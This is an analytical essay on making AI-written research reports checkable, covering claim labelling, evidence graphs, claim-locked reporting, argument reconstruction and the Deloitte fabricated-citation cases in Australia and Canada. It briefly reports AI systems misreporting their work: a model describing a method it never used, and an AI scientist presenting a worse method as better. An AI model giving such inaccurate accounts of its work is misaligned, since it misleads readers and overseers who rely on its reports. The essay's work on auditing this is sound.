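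Mossel concludes that, under current practice, we can't tell whether a model reasoned or plagiarized. That is often fair for a single result, but researchers can test models more generally on questions whose answers didn't exist during training, as Jung and colleagues tried to do with recent Cochrane reviews. Mossel also suggests comparing how models do on older and newer knowledge.

A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can check the proof and ignore how the model found it. But for an inductive claim, undisclosed reuse of a source can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a report cites five studies and adds a conclusion that seems to be the model's own. If the model learned it from a review of those studies, the conclusion adds no new evidence, and a reader who treats it as an independent judgement counts the studies twice.

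### What each kind of statement needs

A checkable argument can therefore replace the actual reasoning if it includes everything that affects how well the evidence supports the claim. What it must include depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind | What the reader needs | In the blood pressure report |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation or summary | The passage | The sentence in trial A that gives the fall of 6 mmHg |
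| Synthesis | The passages and the rule for combining them | Both falls, and the fact that the mean weights them by trial size |
| Inference | The passages and the bridging premises | Study C's result, and premises such as that the fall lasts for years |
| Extrapolation | All of the above that apply, the scope of the studies and the claim, and the search record | Participants aged 40 to 70, a claim about people over 80, and what the agent found when it looked for trials in that group |

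Some syntheses and inferences also need a search record. If the claim "The mean fall across all trials was 4.75 mmHg" is based on trials A and B, it needs one because a third trial could change the mean. The claim wouldn't need one if it were only about those two trials.

The search record should come from the system's own logs, which some research systems already keep in a usable form. If the model instead writes an account of the search afterwards, it can leave out the same 35 studies it left out of the report.

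## Labels and evidence graphs that mark inferred statements

Readers need different information to check a quotation, a synthesis and an extrapolation, so they have to know which one they are reading. Because links don't show this, several research teams have tried to show it in the report itself, by labeling each sentence or graphing the evidence behind it.

### Labels written with each sentence

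GenProve, the model that Wei and colleagues trained to label its own answers, adds a tag after every factual sentence. The tag contains one or more triples, each with a document, a sentence in that document, and a relation (quotation, compression or inference). For example, "Trial A found a fall of 6 mmHg" might get the triple (trial A, sentence 12, quotation). A sentence that draws on several source sentences gets several triples, and their relations can differ. A triple is more useful than a link because readers can go straight to one sentence and know whether to expect the same words there.

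To get training examples, the researchers took long answers from a public question-answering dataset that included the source documents, and had GPT-4o propose triples for each sentence. Three annotators removed or corrected answers with problems such as missing tags or impossible sentence numbers. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported the answer and whether each relation was right, and revised or discarded anything that failed. These checks matter because GPT-4o often mistook inference for compression in the tests on TROVE, but experts who start from its suggestions may still miss some of those errors.

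In the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to reproduce the checked answers with their tags. In the second stage, it wrote several answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combined an answer's similarity to the reference answer with a measure called provenance F1.

To calculate provenance F1, software takes each sentence of the reference answer and finds the most similar sentence in the model's answer. If even that sentence is too different, the score is zero. Otherwise the software compares the two sets of triples:

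- precision = matching triples ÷ triples in the model's tag
- recall = matching triples ÷ triples in the reference tag
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The final score is the average over all reference sentences. Two triples match only if they have the same document, sentence and relation. Suppose the reference tag for "the tablet prevents about 10% of heart attacks and strokes" cites one sentence each from trial A, trial B and study C, and labels all three as inference. The table shows how four possible tags would score.

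| The model's tag | Matching triples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right three sentences, all labelled inference | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| The right three sentences, two of them labelled compression | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| The right three sentences, all labelled compression | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Three irrelevant sentences, all labelled inference | 0 of 3 | 0 |

A model that finds all the right evidence but mislabels how it relates to the claim scores no higher than one that cites irrelevant pages. This strictness is justified because a wrong label of "compression" would lead readers to think they only need to look the claim up. But a low score doesn't show which of the two mistakes the model made.

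### Quotation is much easier to label than inference

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with 14 other models, whose provenance F1 ranged from 3.0 to 44.6 out of 100. Three human experts also rated the tags for each relation on a scale from 0 to 5, using a sample of 200 questions. The table shows GenProve and five of the other models.

| Model | Provenance F1 | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
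|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.2 | 3.25 | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

All 15 models scored higher on quotation than on inference. None of the 14 untrained models scored above 1.26 on inference. A language model that judged the same task found a similar gap.

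These ratings don't show that the inferences were bad. The rule was to give a zero if the reference answer contained an inference and the model's answer had no inference tag, even if the model had cited the right sentences and tagged them as compression. When the experts ignored the tags, they gave GPT-5's text 4.24 out of 5, so its answers were good despite the poor labelling.

GenProve had also learned this dataset's labelling conventions from thousands of examples, while the other models had only a prompt with definitions and one example. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it recognises inferences better than GPT-5 in general. Most of its advantage came from imitating the examples, since the second stage of training raised provenance F1 only from 50.5 to 51.2, though it improved the judge's overall score more clearly. When the researchers rewarded the tags alone, F1 rose to 60.3,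 but the answers became much less similar to the reference answers. Developers who reward labels too heavily may therefore make the reports worse even as the labels improve.

A bigger problem for research reports is that GenProve has no label for a claim that goes beyond its sources. Wei and colleagues dropped TROVE's category "other" because it was rare and too vague to train on, and their experts removed unsupported sentences from the data. All three remaining labels imply that the cited sentences support the claim. If the model goes beyond its sources and writes that the tablet helps people over 80, it can either call this an inference, which is wrong by the scheme's definition, or leave out the tag. Readers would probably find the label "not supported by these sources" the most useful.

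### From records of activity to records of support

A tag connects a sentence to its sources but can't show the steps in between. The 10% figure depends on the mean fall of 4.75 mmHg, which depends on two trials and a choice of weights. A graph can show all of this, with the sources, steps and claims as nodes and the relations between them as edges.

The established standard for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes something's history using entities (such as documents), activities (such as a search) and agents (the people or programs responsible). A PROV graph of the blood pressure report could record that a research agent carried out a drafting run, that the run used all three studies, and that it produced the report. This record could be accurate even if every conclusion in the report were wrong. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) point out in *The Knowledge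 Layer Model (KLM)* that PROV can express that an output came from a document, but leaves open whether the document supports a particular claim.

AAR, the standard that Rasheed and colleagues proposed in February 2026, is meant to fill this gap. Its graphs have three kinds of node:

- A source node holds an excerpt, its address and the time of retrieval.
- A reasoning node holds one inference, its type, and the name of the model that made it.
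- A claim node holds a statement and its position in the report.

Each edge has a type, which is "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" edge also has a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one node entails the other. Three scores then summarise the graph:

- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims
- provenance soundness = citations whose entailment score is above a threshold ÷ all citations
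- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between sources

(A fourth measure, audit effort, is the time an expert needs to check a claim.)

### Recomputing the AAR example

The paper calculates scores for its example about retrieved documents and the accuracy of long answers. The agent has four sources and makes three claims: that retrieval improves accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the improvements hold across model sizes and domains. In one version, the report does not record the reasoning.

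Only one of the three claims, the one about 14–18%, can be traced to its sources, so coverage is 1/3, or 0.33. Only one of the report's four citations has an entailment score above 0.5, so soundness is 1/4, or 0.25. The figure's caption explains the 0.25 this way, but the main text explains it by saying that only one of four claim nodes has a complete path. That can't be right, because there are only three claims, and complete paths are used to calculate coverage, not soundness.

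The transparency score is harder to reproduce because the definition counts conflicts between two sources, while both hidden contradictions listed in the caption are between a source and a claim. Counting them anyway would give 0/2, or 0. In one of them, a retrieved source contradicts the 14–18% claim, which is the only claim that counts as traced.

The other version, with explicit reasoning nodes, gets a perfect 1.0 on all three scores. However, the caption mentions only one contradiction that this version reveals. If both contradictions count and the system reported only one, its transparency would be 0.5.

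The scores have a more serious problem when applied to the blood pressure report. Suppose the report cites trials A and B for the 4.75 figure, all three studies for the 10% figure, and trials A and B for the benefit in people over 80. Every claim has a path back to its sources, so coverage is 1.0. But soundness tests each citation separately, as the DeepTRACE audit did, and none of the seven entails its claim alone, so a strict checker would give a soundness score of zero. Rasheed and colleagues want systems to block claims that fail such checks, which under this definition of soundness would block correct syntheses along with the extrapolation.

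Scoring transparency accurately depends on someone finding all the conflicts. Suppose the sources disagree on ten points and the agent notices and reports only four. Its true score is 0.4, but if the agent also counts the conflicts, it will calculate 4/4, or 1.0.

The paper doesn't report a test of AAR on a working agent. It promises in the introduction to demonstrate instrumentation "at scale", but the only scores it gives are the ones in this example. We therefore don't know how accurately an agent could build such a graph, or whether a higher score would make a report more reliable.

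### Better models and ordinary logs

Rasheed and colleagues reject the objection that larger models will make this infrastructure unnecessary, arguing that users need to know which sources support a conclusion even when it is correct. This is convincing for readers who have to defend the conclusion to others, but less so for those who only want a reliable answer. For them, a good enough track record could replace the graph, although nobody has published one for extrapolations. Better models would presumably also build better graphs, so progress in models is as much a reason to use the standard as to skip it.

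Ordinary logs don't link claims to evidence, so people have to reconstruct the reasoning by hand. This is the reply to another objection, that such logs are enough. People evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist had to spend hours reading code and logs to work out how it came to present a less efficient method as more efficient.

Evidence graphs have a weakness that logs don't, because a reasoning node contains whatever the model writes about its own inference, while ordinary software logs every search whether or not the model considers it important. It seems best for software to create the source nodes from the logs and for the model to write only the reasoning nodes. The graph should also show which parts came from the model.

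### Fixing the claims before the prose

Another approach is to stop the model from choosing the claims at all. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this claim-locked reporting in *Provenance Before Prose*. It starts from statistical results that an ordinary analysis has already produced, and works as follows:

1. A program turns the results into a ledger of permitted claims. Each entry contains the claim's wording, its numbers, the direction of the effect, pointers to the results behind it, and how strongly the report may state it. If a pointer leads nowhere, the claim doesn't enter the ledger.
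2. An auditing program checks each claim against a fixed list of statistical risks.
3. Another program applies the audit. It can weaken a claim or ban it, but never strengthen it.
4. A template inserts the numbers, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

The paper's worked example compares the brains of people with obesity and people of normal weight. The analysis found that 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between the groups. After it adjusted for body mass index, only 8 still differed. Body mass index also determined the groups, so the original differences mostly reflected the index rather than a separate effect of obesity.

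A model that can choose which numbers to report might include the 10,041 and omit the 8. The ledger puts both numbers in a single claim, which must be worded cautiously and cannot use phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

Fan and colleagues tested the method by generating several reports from the same results and measuring how much their numbers overlapped. The overlap is the count of numbers in both reports divided by the count in either. Two reports with five numbers each, four of them shared, would score 4/6, or 67%. When a language model selected the numbers for a template, the reports scored 61.1%. Claim-locked reporting scored higher than this kind of template by 37.4 percentage points on the brain imaging reports and 20.5 on summaries of clinical trials.

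The large improvement is unsurprising, because the method is designed to stop the numbers from varying. Consistent numbers can still be wrong, since a mistake in the ledger would appear in every report. The researchers checked correctness separately and report that blinded human reviews support the observed trend in how well the reports preserved the direction of an effect. But the clinical trial test left out results with no significant difference, which a model could easily exaggerate.

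For the blood pressure report, the ledger could include the 4.75 and how it was weighted. It would not include the benefit for people over 80, because no result in either trial covers them. The auditor checks inferential scope, among other things, so this design comes closest of those discussed here to testing for extrapolation.

This approach is inflexible because someone has to foresee the types of claim and the risks in each field, and the evidence has to exist as structured data. It may suit a company that produces the same statistical report every month, but a user who asks an open question about semaglutide and hospital costs wants conclusions that nobody has listed in advance. The model's connecting sentences could also break the rules, for example by adding that the tablet "matters at every age".

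### Rebuilding the argument afterwards

A model can try to reconstruct the argument of an existing text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARCHE*, using the introductions of 70 articles from *Nature Communications* and the abstracts of the papers they cite. Each model had to build a tree that leads from individual statements to the article's central idea.

Each step in the tree is a deduction, an induction or an abduction, and each type requires two kinds of premise. A deduction needs a rule and a case, an induction needs a common pattern and particular observations, and an abduction needs existing knowledge and a phenomenon to explain. A premise can come from the introduction or a cited abstract, or the model can add one that the authors left unstated. Because the tree marks where each premise came from, it shows bridging premises, which GenProve's tags and AAR's graphs do not.

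In the blood pressure report, study C's figure would be the rule and the fall of 4.75 mmHg would be the case. The assumption that the fall lasts for years would appear as a statement the model added, so a reader could see that no source contains it.

The models did this badly. Three language models voted on whether each step was valid, and a step with an impossible combination of labels failed automatically. Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode did best, with 41.4% of its steps valid, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4o. If steps fail independently, a three-step chain at 41.4% per step has a 7% chance of being entirely valid.

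Claude Opus 4 covered the largest share of the articles' key concepts, 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were valid. The three voting models agreed with human labels more than 88% of the time, but they were also among the ten models tested, so they were partly judging their own work. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Even a perfect tree wouldn't show how the scientists reached their idea. Li and colleagues score whether the steps are valid and whether they contain the main concepts, not whether the scientists reasoned that way. The tree is a logical substitute in Reichenbach's sense. It could help someone evaluate an argument, but it can't recover a search or an assumption that the text doesn't reflect.

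### Labels calculated by rules

The Knowledge Layer Model is an open specification for a record that accompanies each AI answer and links claims to evidence. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, convert the scores in the record into one of six labels. Software applies the rules in the order shown and stops at the first that fits.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
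| Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
| Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
| Uncertain | None of the above |

This is one registered version of the rules, and the live system may not use it. With such rules, anyone who has the scores can recalculate the label. The specification also requires a system to record a missing score as missing, with a reason, instead of entering a zero or a made-up default.

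The label depends partly on declared confidence, which is presumably what the system states about itself, so a more confident model could improve its label without any better evidence. For example, an answer with an evidence score of 0.40, coherence of 0.60, freshness of 0.90 and grounded confidence of 0.50 is "uncertain" if its declared confidence is 0.40, but "probable" if its declared confidence is 0.50.

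Software also skips any condition that needs a missing score, so an answer whose freshness is unknown can never be labelled "outdated" but can still be labelled "stable".

The labels describe how strong the evidence is, not how the model reached the claim. The 10% figure and the benefit for people over 80 could both be labelled "probable", although a reader would need to check them in different ways.

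Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for the company behind the main implementation, are unusually open about what failed. One diagnostic scored how well a source supported a claim by comparing the words in each. The researchers tested whether it could tell 12 claims that the source did not address from 64 that the source contradicted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.008, so it ranked about 6 of the 768 possible pairs correctly.

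This is probably because a contradiction shares most of its words with the claim it refutes. "The tablet does not lower blood pressure" is worded almost the same as the claim that it does, whereas a source that doesn't address the claim might have hardly any of those words. The company reportedly still displays this score in its live system, although the score doesn't affect the label.

A separate contradiction detector caught 52 of 59 contradictions in a constructed test but did much worse on real answers. The better of its two versions flagged 33 of 59 answers that contained invented material. It also flagged 46 of 137 clean answers, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

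In another failure, the software that packed evidence into the model's context cut off the text containing the answer in 118 of 221 selected cases. A repaired version kept that text in all 221. A list of retrieved documents would look the same in both situations, which is a good reason to record the text that reached the model.

### Keeping a label through summarisation

Even an accurate label is useless if the agent drops it while condensing its notes. In a note such as "semaglutide could cut hospital costs (one projection, unconfirmed)", the words in brackets are easy to cut.

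*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether labels help a claim stay qualified when a language model compresses it. Each of 60 claims was written as a note in two versions. One gave the claim's source and level of certainty in a bracketed aside, and the other gave them in labelled fields such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A language model compressed the note together with several others. A separate model call, which wasn't told which version it had, then judged whether the compressed text still presented the claim as qualified.

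| Test | Labelled field | Bracketed aside | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 15.3 |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 15.6 |

The differences come from the raw counts, so they may differ slightly from the rounded percentages. Kwon publicly registered a prediction before the third test, and the result was within the predicted range. Labels helped both models. Writing the qualification as a full sentence helped Haiku but made no difference for Sonnet, and padding the aside with extra words didn't help either model.

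In these tests, the models had to compress eight notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. The effect was small when they had more room, as a research agent usually would. Even with labelled fields, Haiku lost about 70% of the qualifications, either by storing the claim as a plain fact or by dropping the claim entirely. One independent researcher wrote the claims and did the human checks, and all the models came from Anthropic.

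The fields worked worst when sources disagreed, because both sides have to fit into one short phrase in a single "SOURCE" field. This is a serious limitation for research reports, where studies often conflict. Kwon suggests a format with room for several attributions but hasn't tested one.

A program can check some of the fields without a language model. For example, if the source text contains a hedge, the certainty field must not read "asserted", and if the text names a speaker, the source field must not be empty. These rules catch missing information, but they would not catch a wrong speaker's name.

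### When the model labels its own work

All of these designs face the objection that a model's label for its own claim can be as unfaithful as the rest of its text. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by a method it hadn't used, and a model could likewise label a remembered fact as a quotation from trial A.

GenProve has this problem too. It writes each tag after the sentence, so the tag can't have influenced that sentence, and its training rewards agreement with the experts' labels. A model that answered from its training and then found a matching sentence could get a perfect score. The other designs depend less on the model's description of itself, but they have different drawbacks.

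| Design | What produces the label or link | Does it escape the objection? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | The model, after each sentence | No | Needs thousands of checked examples |
| AAR | The agent, as it works | Only for parts that software fills in from logs | Someone has to build and test it |
| Claim-locked reporting | Programs, before the model writes | Yes, for the locked claims | Can't handle open-ended conclusions |
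| ARCHE | A model, from the finished text | It avoids the issue, because it doesn't claim to record the original reasoning | Most steps are invalid |
| Knowledge Layer Model | Fixed rules applied to scores | Partly, but declared confidence can change the label | The scores may not measure support |

Claim-locked reporting comes closest to fully solving this problem, because its numbers can be traced in the same way as a spreadsheet's totals. For open-ended research, a developer could instead test a model's labels by changing the source that a label names and checking whether the sentence changes too. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this on five cases, and the answer followed the altered source in all of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 57%. The test also requires running the model again for every source.

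An unfaithful label can still be useful if readers treat it as a claim to check. Some false labels are easy to catch, because a program can search the source for the words of a supposed quotation and a person can compare a supposed summary with the cited sentence. If the model wrongly labels a quotation as an inference, the reader wastes a few minutes but isn't misled. Labeling an inference as a summary is more dangerous, because readers may think the source says something that the model inferred.

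A cautious system could therefore treat every claim as an inference until a program or a person confirms a safer label. Readers would have more to check at first, but the model could no longer make a conclusion look like a summary just by labeling it a summary.

This wouldn't solve the problem of missing premises. A program can confirm that trial A contains the words "6 mmHg", but not that a model has listed everything the 10% depends on. If the model leaves out one of the five premises, such as the one about the fall lasting for years, the label is still correct and the links still work, so the reader has to notice the gap.

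## Auditing a report written with AI

Readers can easily overlook a missing premise because nothing in the text shows that it's missing. The best-known failures of reports written with AI were much cruder. In 2025, people who looked up the references in two government reports found that some of the cited works didn't exist.

### A partial refund in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system behind automated welfare penalties. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, had 237 pages and cost A$440,000, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed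 to be outside her field. He eventually found up to 20 errors in the report.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released a journalist's questions to the government, which list some of the report's errors. The report cited two books by Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The report used this article to justify a principle of software design, but according to the journalist, the article argues against overly restrictive welfare conditions.

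The most serious error concerned a court case about welfare debts. The report quoted a judge as saying that the decision-maker needs evidence that a debt is owed, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. According to a second enquiry, in another set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Rudge considered this worse than the invented books because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was following the law.

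In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said that at the end of the review its staff had asked AI tools to complete and format a list of sources and some draft citations. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case. Staff checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology to the employment department, Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

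The employment department had agreed to a different use of AI, analysing the IT system's code. It complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte's letter claimed otherwise. It also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed.

Deloitte then reviewed the whole report under the direction of its Chief Risk Officer, and the department published a corrected version in October. The report was later corrected again. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that a third version replaced the October one in February 2026.

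### The same problem in Canada

Deloitte had also written a plan for the health workforce of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province with a shortage of doctors and nurses. The province paid C$1,598,485 for it, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. In November 2025, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an investigation by the local news outlet The Independent, found that the plan cited research papers that don't exist.

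Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that one of the invented papers listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, as an author. She had worked with only three of the six other people listed. Deloitte Canada told Paoli that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" and that the corrections didn't affect the findings. The province said Deloitte had acknowledged four errors.

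In 2026, GPTZero reported similar problems in documents from EY Canada, KPMG and PwC Middle East. GPTZero sells AI detection software, so it benefits from such findings. But anyone can check for themselves whether a cited work exists.

An invented reference is the easiest fault to find, because anyone can search a library catalogue or ask the supposed author and get a clear answer. Neither check would reveal a weak inference, so finding invented references in reports teaches us little about how many of the inferences in those reports were weak.

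### What the invented references had supported

The Australian department said that the corrections had not changed the substance of the report or its recommendations. The corrected version of Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion document, also states that the updates "in no way impact or affect" its findings. If so, the findings did not depend on the material that was corrected, and the question of what did support them remains open.

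The most charitable explanation is that the findings were based on other evidence. Deloitte's staff had analysed code and interviewed officials, and many of the footnotes refer to interview records and documents that Deloitte keeps on file. A finding about how the software calculates a penalty could easily be right even if every law book in the footnotes were invented. In that case, though, the books never supported the finding, and the citations, which Rudge called "tokens of legitimacy", only made it look better researched.

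Another possibility is that Deloitte found new sources for the old sentences. The department's documents include a spreadsheet of checks on each reference. Next to one of the invented books attributed to Crawford, a column headed "Deloitte reference" lists a different work that she co-wrote, *Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws*. If this was the replacement, Deloitte, like a CitationAgent, looked for a document to fit a sentence that was already written.

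Replacing a source in this way can be legitimate, since the new source may support the claim. But in the original version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Statement of Assurance*, this footnote belongs to a sentence about Deloitte's own methods, which included a review of academic literature. The footnote cites the invented book as an example of what the reviewers had read, so a real book is a valid replacement only if they had read it at the time.

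The charitable answer is also less convincing in the Canadian case, where, according to Paoli, the report based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on invented papers. Such conclusions need figures for costs and benefits, and if the papers don't exist, somebody has to explain where the figures came from.

### From the claim back to the source

Financial auditors check a company's accounts in two directions. In vouching, they take an entry in the accounts and look for the invoice behind it, which can reveal sales that never happened. In tracing, they take an invoice from the files and look for it in the accounts, which can reveal bills the company left out. Both checks are useful for a report written with AI.

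To check a report backwards, an auditor starts with a claim and checks whether the source exists, whether it contains what the report attributes to it, and whether that supports the claim. Auditors may be tempted to stop early. Three days before the final report, an official at the Australian department sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues". Nine were broken links, including three that led to a "page not found" error. So somebody had clicked on the links but treated the failures as typing mistakes, as some clearly were, because the web addresses contained stray spaces. Clicking on links couldn't have exposed Crawford's books, because their footnotes had none.

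The spreadsheet made after the scandal was more thorough but still covered only the early steps. Of its first 45 entries, 13 needed further review, for reasons that ranged from a wrong publication date to a document nobody could find. The rest were "accurate". The spreadsheet has columns for the reference, the finding, notes and a link, but none for whether the source supports the sentence it is attached to, so an irrelevant book would pass if its title and year were right.

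Several entries marked as accurate are interview records, with a note that they aren't publicly available. An outsider can't tell from this whether anyone compared the records with the report.

### From the sources forward to the report

A checker who works backwards from the report sees only what is in it, so they can't find evidence it left out. To notice that the blood pressure report left out study D, in which the tablet doesn't help people over 80, a checker has to start from the list of everything the agent retrieved and look for study D in the report.

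Looking for evidence that a report left out takes fewer checks than one might expect. Suppose an agent found 40 studies, of which 25 favour a claim and 15 don't, and the report cites only five favourable ones. The 35 uncited studies include all 15 unfavourable ones, so a checker who reads five of those 35 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one unfavourable study. Finding one gives the checker a reason to ask how the agent chose its evidence.

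The list has to come from the system's logs. The same idea works for research by people. An auditor with access to Deloitte's files could start from an interview record and look for anything in it that is missing from the findings.

### Rerunning the analysis

If a claim depends on a calculation, a checker can rerun the code to see whether it produces the figure in the report.

Rerunning the analysis doesn't catch a bad choice in it, because the rerun repeats that choice. The next step is to change a choice and see how much the result changes. In the blood pressure report, replacing the size-weighted mean with a plain average gives a fall of 5 mmHg instead of 4.75, which hardly matters. A result that disappears when somebody makes an equally reasonable choice deserves much less confidence. The strictest check is to give another analyst the data without the code, as Mitchener and colleagues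 did when they tested the data analyses in Kosmos reports.

This kind of check would suit Deloitte's agreed use of AI, the analysis of the department's code, because the findings may well depend on that analysis. The letter that accompanied the corrected report lists changes to citations, the case summary, the wording and the description of the method, but not a rerun of the code analysis. A rerun with a language model might give a different answer, so a useful check would need the saved output from the original run and a programmer to read some of the same code.

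The revised method section also discloses the code analysis. According to the letter, this disclosure covers the AI use the department had agreed to, though journalists reported it as an admission that Deloitte had used AI to write the report. The letter doesn't mention any disclosure of the tools that completed the citations.

### Writing the premises down

A rerun can confirm the arithmetic behind the 10% fall in heart attacks and strokes, but not the five bridging premises. A checker has to record those premises before anyone can judge them. The record could be very short, like this table, which covers three of the five.

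| Premise behind the 10% | Evidence in the three studies | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The fall in blood pressure lasts for years | None, because both trials ended after 12 weeks | If the fall shrinks to 2 mmHg, the benefit is about 4% |
| The new tablet protects people as much as older drugs do for the same fall | None, because study C covers only older drugs | The benefit could be larger or smaller |
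| Each unit of a small fall has the same proportional effect | Study C gives one figure, for 10 mmHg | On a straight line, the benefit is 9.5% |

The last column shows where to spend time. The person who signs the report can also accept a premise without evidence, as long as the record shows they did so knowingly.

A written list of premises can still be incomplete. It may help to have someone who hasn't read the report's argument write the list, using only the sources and the conclusion. That person is more likely to ask why anyone would expect an effect measured over 12 weeks to last.

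### What auditing standards and public contracts require

Auditors of financial statements already have to keep records of this kind. International Standard on Auditing 500 requires them to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. Standard 230 requires working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. A PDF with links would fail that test because an outsider could see the conclusions and some of the evidence, but not the work that connects them.

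Consultancy reports don't automatically come under these standards. Deloitte did its "assurance review" under a government agreement for management advice, so the contract matters.

The Australian government had introduced some safeguards before the scandal. Contracts have included a duty to notify the government of significant events since May 2023, and a code of conduct for suppliers took effect in July 2024, according to a briefing by the Department of Finance. Neither settled the Deloitte case. The firm argued in its letter that the errors were not the kind of event the clause covers. According to another briefing by the department, the minister reports breaches of the code to the Senate only for consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more. Deloitte's contract was worth less than a quarter of that.

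By December 2025, the finance department was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on the list of approved suppliers (Bloomberg Law, *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse*, 2025). Brake (2026) reports that the professional regulator for accountants in Newfoundland and Labrador couldn't investigate because it has no power over Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the plan.

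Canada's federal procurement department now requires suppliers to disclose any use of AI in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. This is sensible, but suppliers may not disclose every use. In the Australian case, Deloitte disclosed one use of AI in advance, and the Australian department assessed the risks and agreed. The known errors came from another use, a routine formatting job that nobody seems to have thought worth mentioning.

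Disclosing that AI was used describes the report as a whole, but a checker needs to know how each claim was reached. A contract could require the supplier to hand over the records needed to check the claims, such as the search log, the passages behind each claim, the code and the list of premises. A buyer is more likely to get these records by asking before paying the last instalment than by waiting until a newspaper has reported problems.

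### Choosing which claims to check

Few buyers can check everything, so they have to choose a sample. The choice matters because errors can be concentrated in one type of statement. In the Kosmos results, 21 of the 102 statements were wrong, including eight of the 19 interpretations.

Suppose a checker has the same 102 statements but doesn't know which 21 are wrong. If they check 19 at random, they will find about four errors on average (19 × 21 ÷ 102). If they check the 19 interpretations instead, they will find eight. A checker with time for 40 statements could check all the interpretations and 21 of the other 83, chosen at random.

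| Statements checked | Errors found on average |
|---|---|
| 19 at random | 3.9 |
| The 19 interpretations | 8 |
| 40 at random | 8.2 |
| The 19 interpretations and 21 others at random | 11.3 |

A random sample can also miss the worst problems completely. The chance that 20 random statements include none of the eight wrong interpretations is about 16%. Finding no errors in the sample also doesn't rule out many errors in the report. If 12 of the 102 statements were wrong, a random 20 would still contain no errors about 6% of the time.

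The checker can only draw the better sample if they know which statements are interpretations, which is the most practical argument for labelling claims by kind. If the model that wrote the report also assigns the labels, it may give some wrong interpretations a safer label. It is worth including statements with safe labels in the sample for this reason, and because 13 of the 21 errors weren't in interpretations.

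A targeted sample misrepresents the error rate of the whole report unless the checker corrects for the targeting. Eight errors in 19 targeted statements is a rate of 42%, which would mean 43 errors if it held for all 102 statements in the report. Suppose the checker also examines 21 of the other 83 statements and finds three errors. Scaling those up to all 83 gives about 12 errors, and adding the eight from the targeted sample gives an estimate of 20 for the whole report, compared with a true total of 21.

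The choice of what to check can also depend on how long checking takes. An interpretation was about 2.7 times as likely to be wrong as a calculation or literature statement. If it takes more than 2.7 times as long to check as one of these, a checker will find more errors per hour by checking the calculations and literature statements. They may still prefer to check the interpretations, because a wrong conclusion about a drug usually does more harm than a wrong sample size.

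### When checking costs more than redoing the work

Measuring audit effort in expert minutes per claim lets a buyer compare the work of checking a report with the work of writing it again.

Among the studies already discussed, only TROVE reports a comparable figure. Its annotators needed roughly six minutes per sentence just to find the source sentences and name the relationship. Judging whether an inference is good would take longer.

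The times in the next table are invented, but the calculation works with any others.

| Kind of claim | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation or summary | 40 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Synthesis | 25 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Inference | 25 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Extrapolation | 10 | 40 | 6.7 |
| Total | 100 | | 19.5 |

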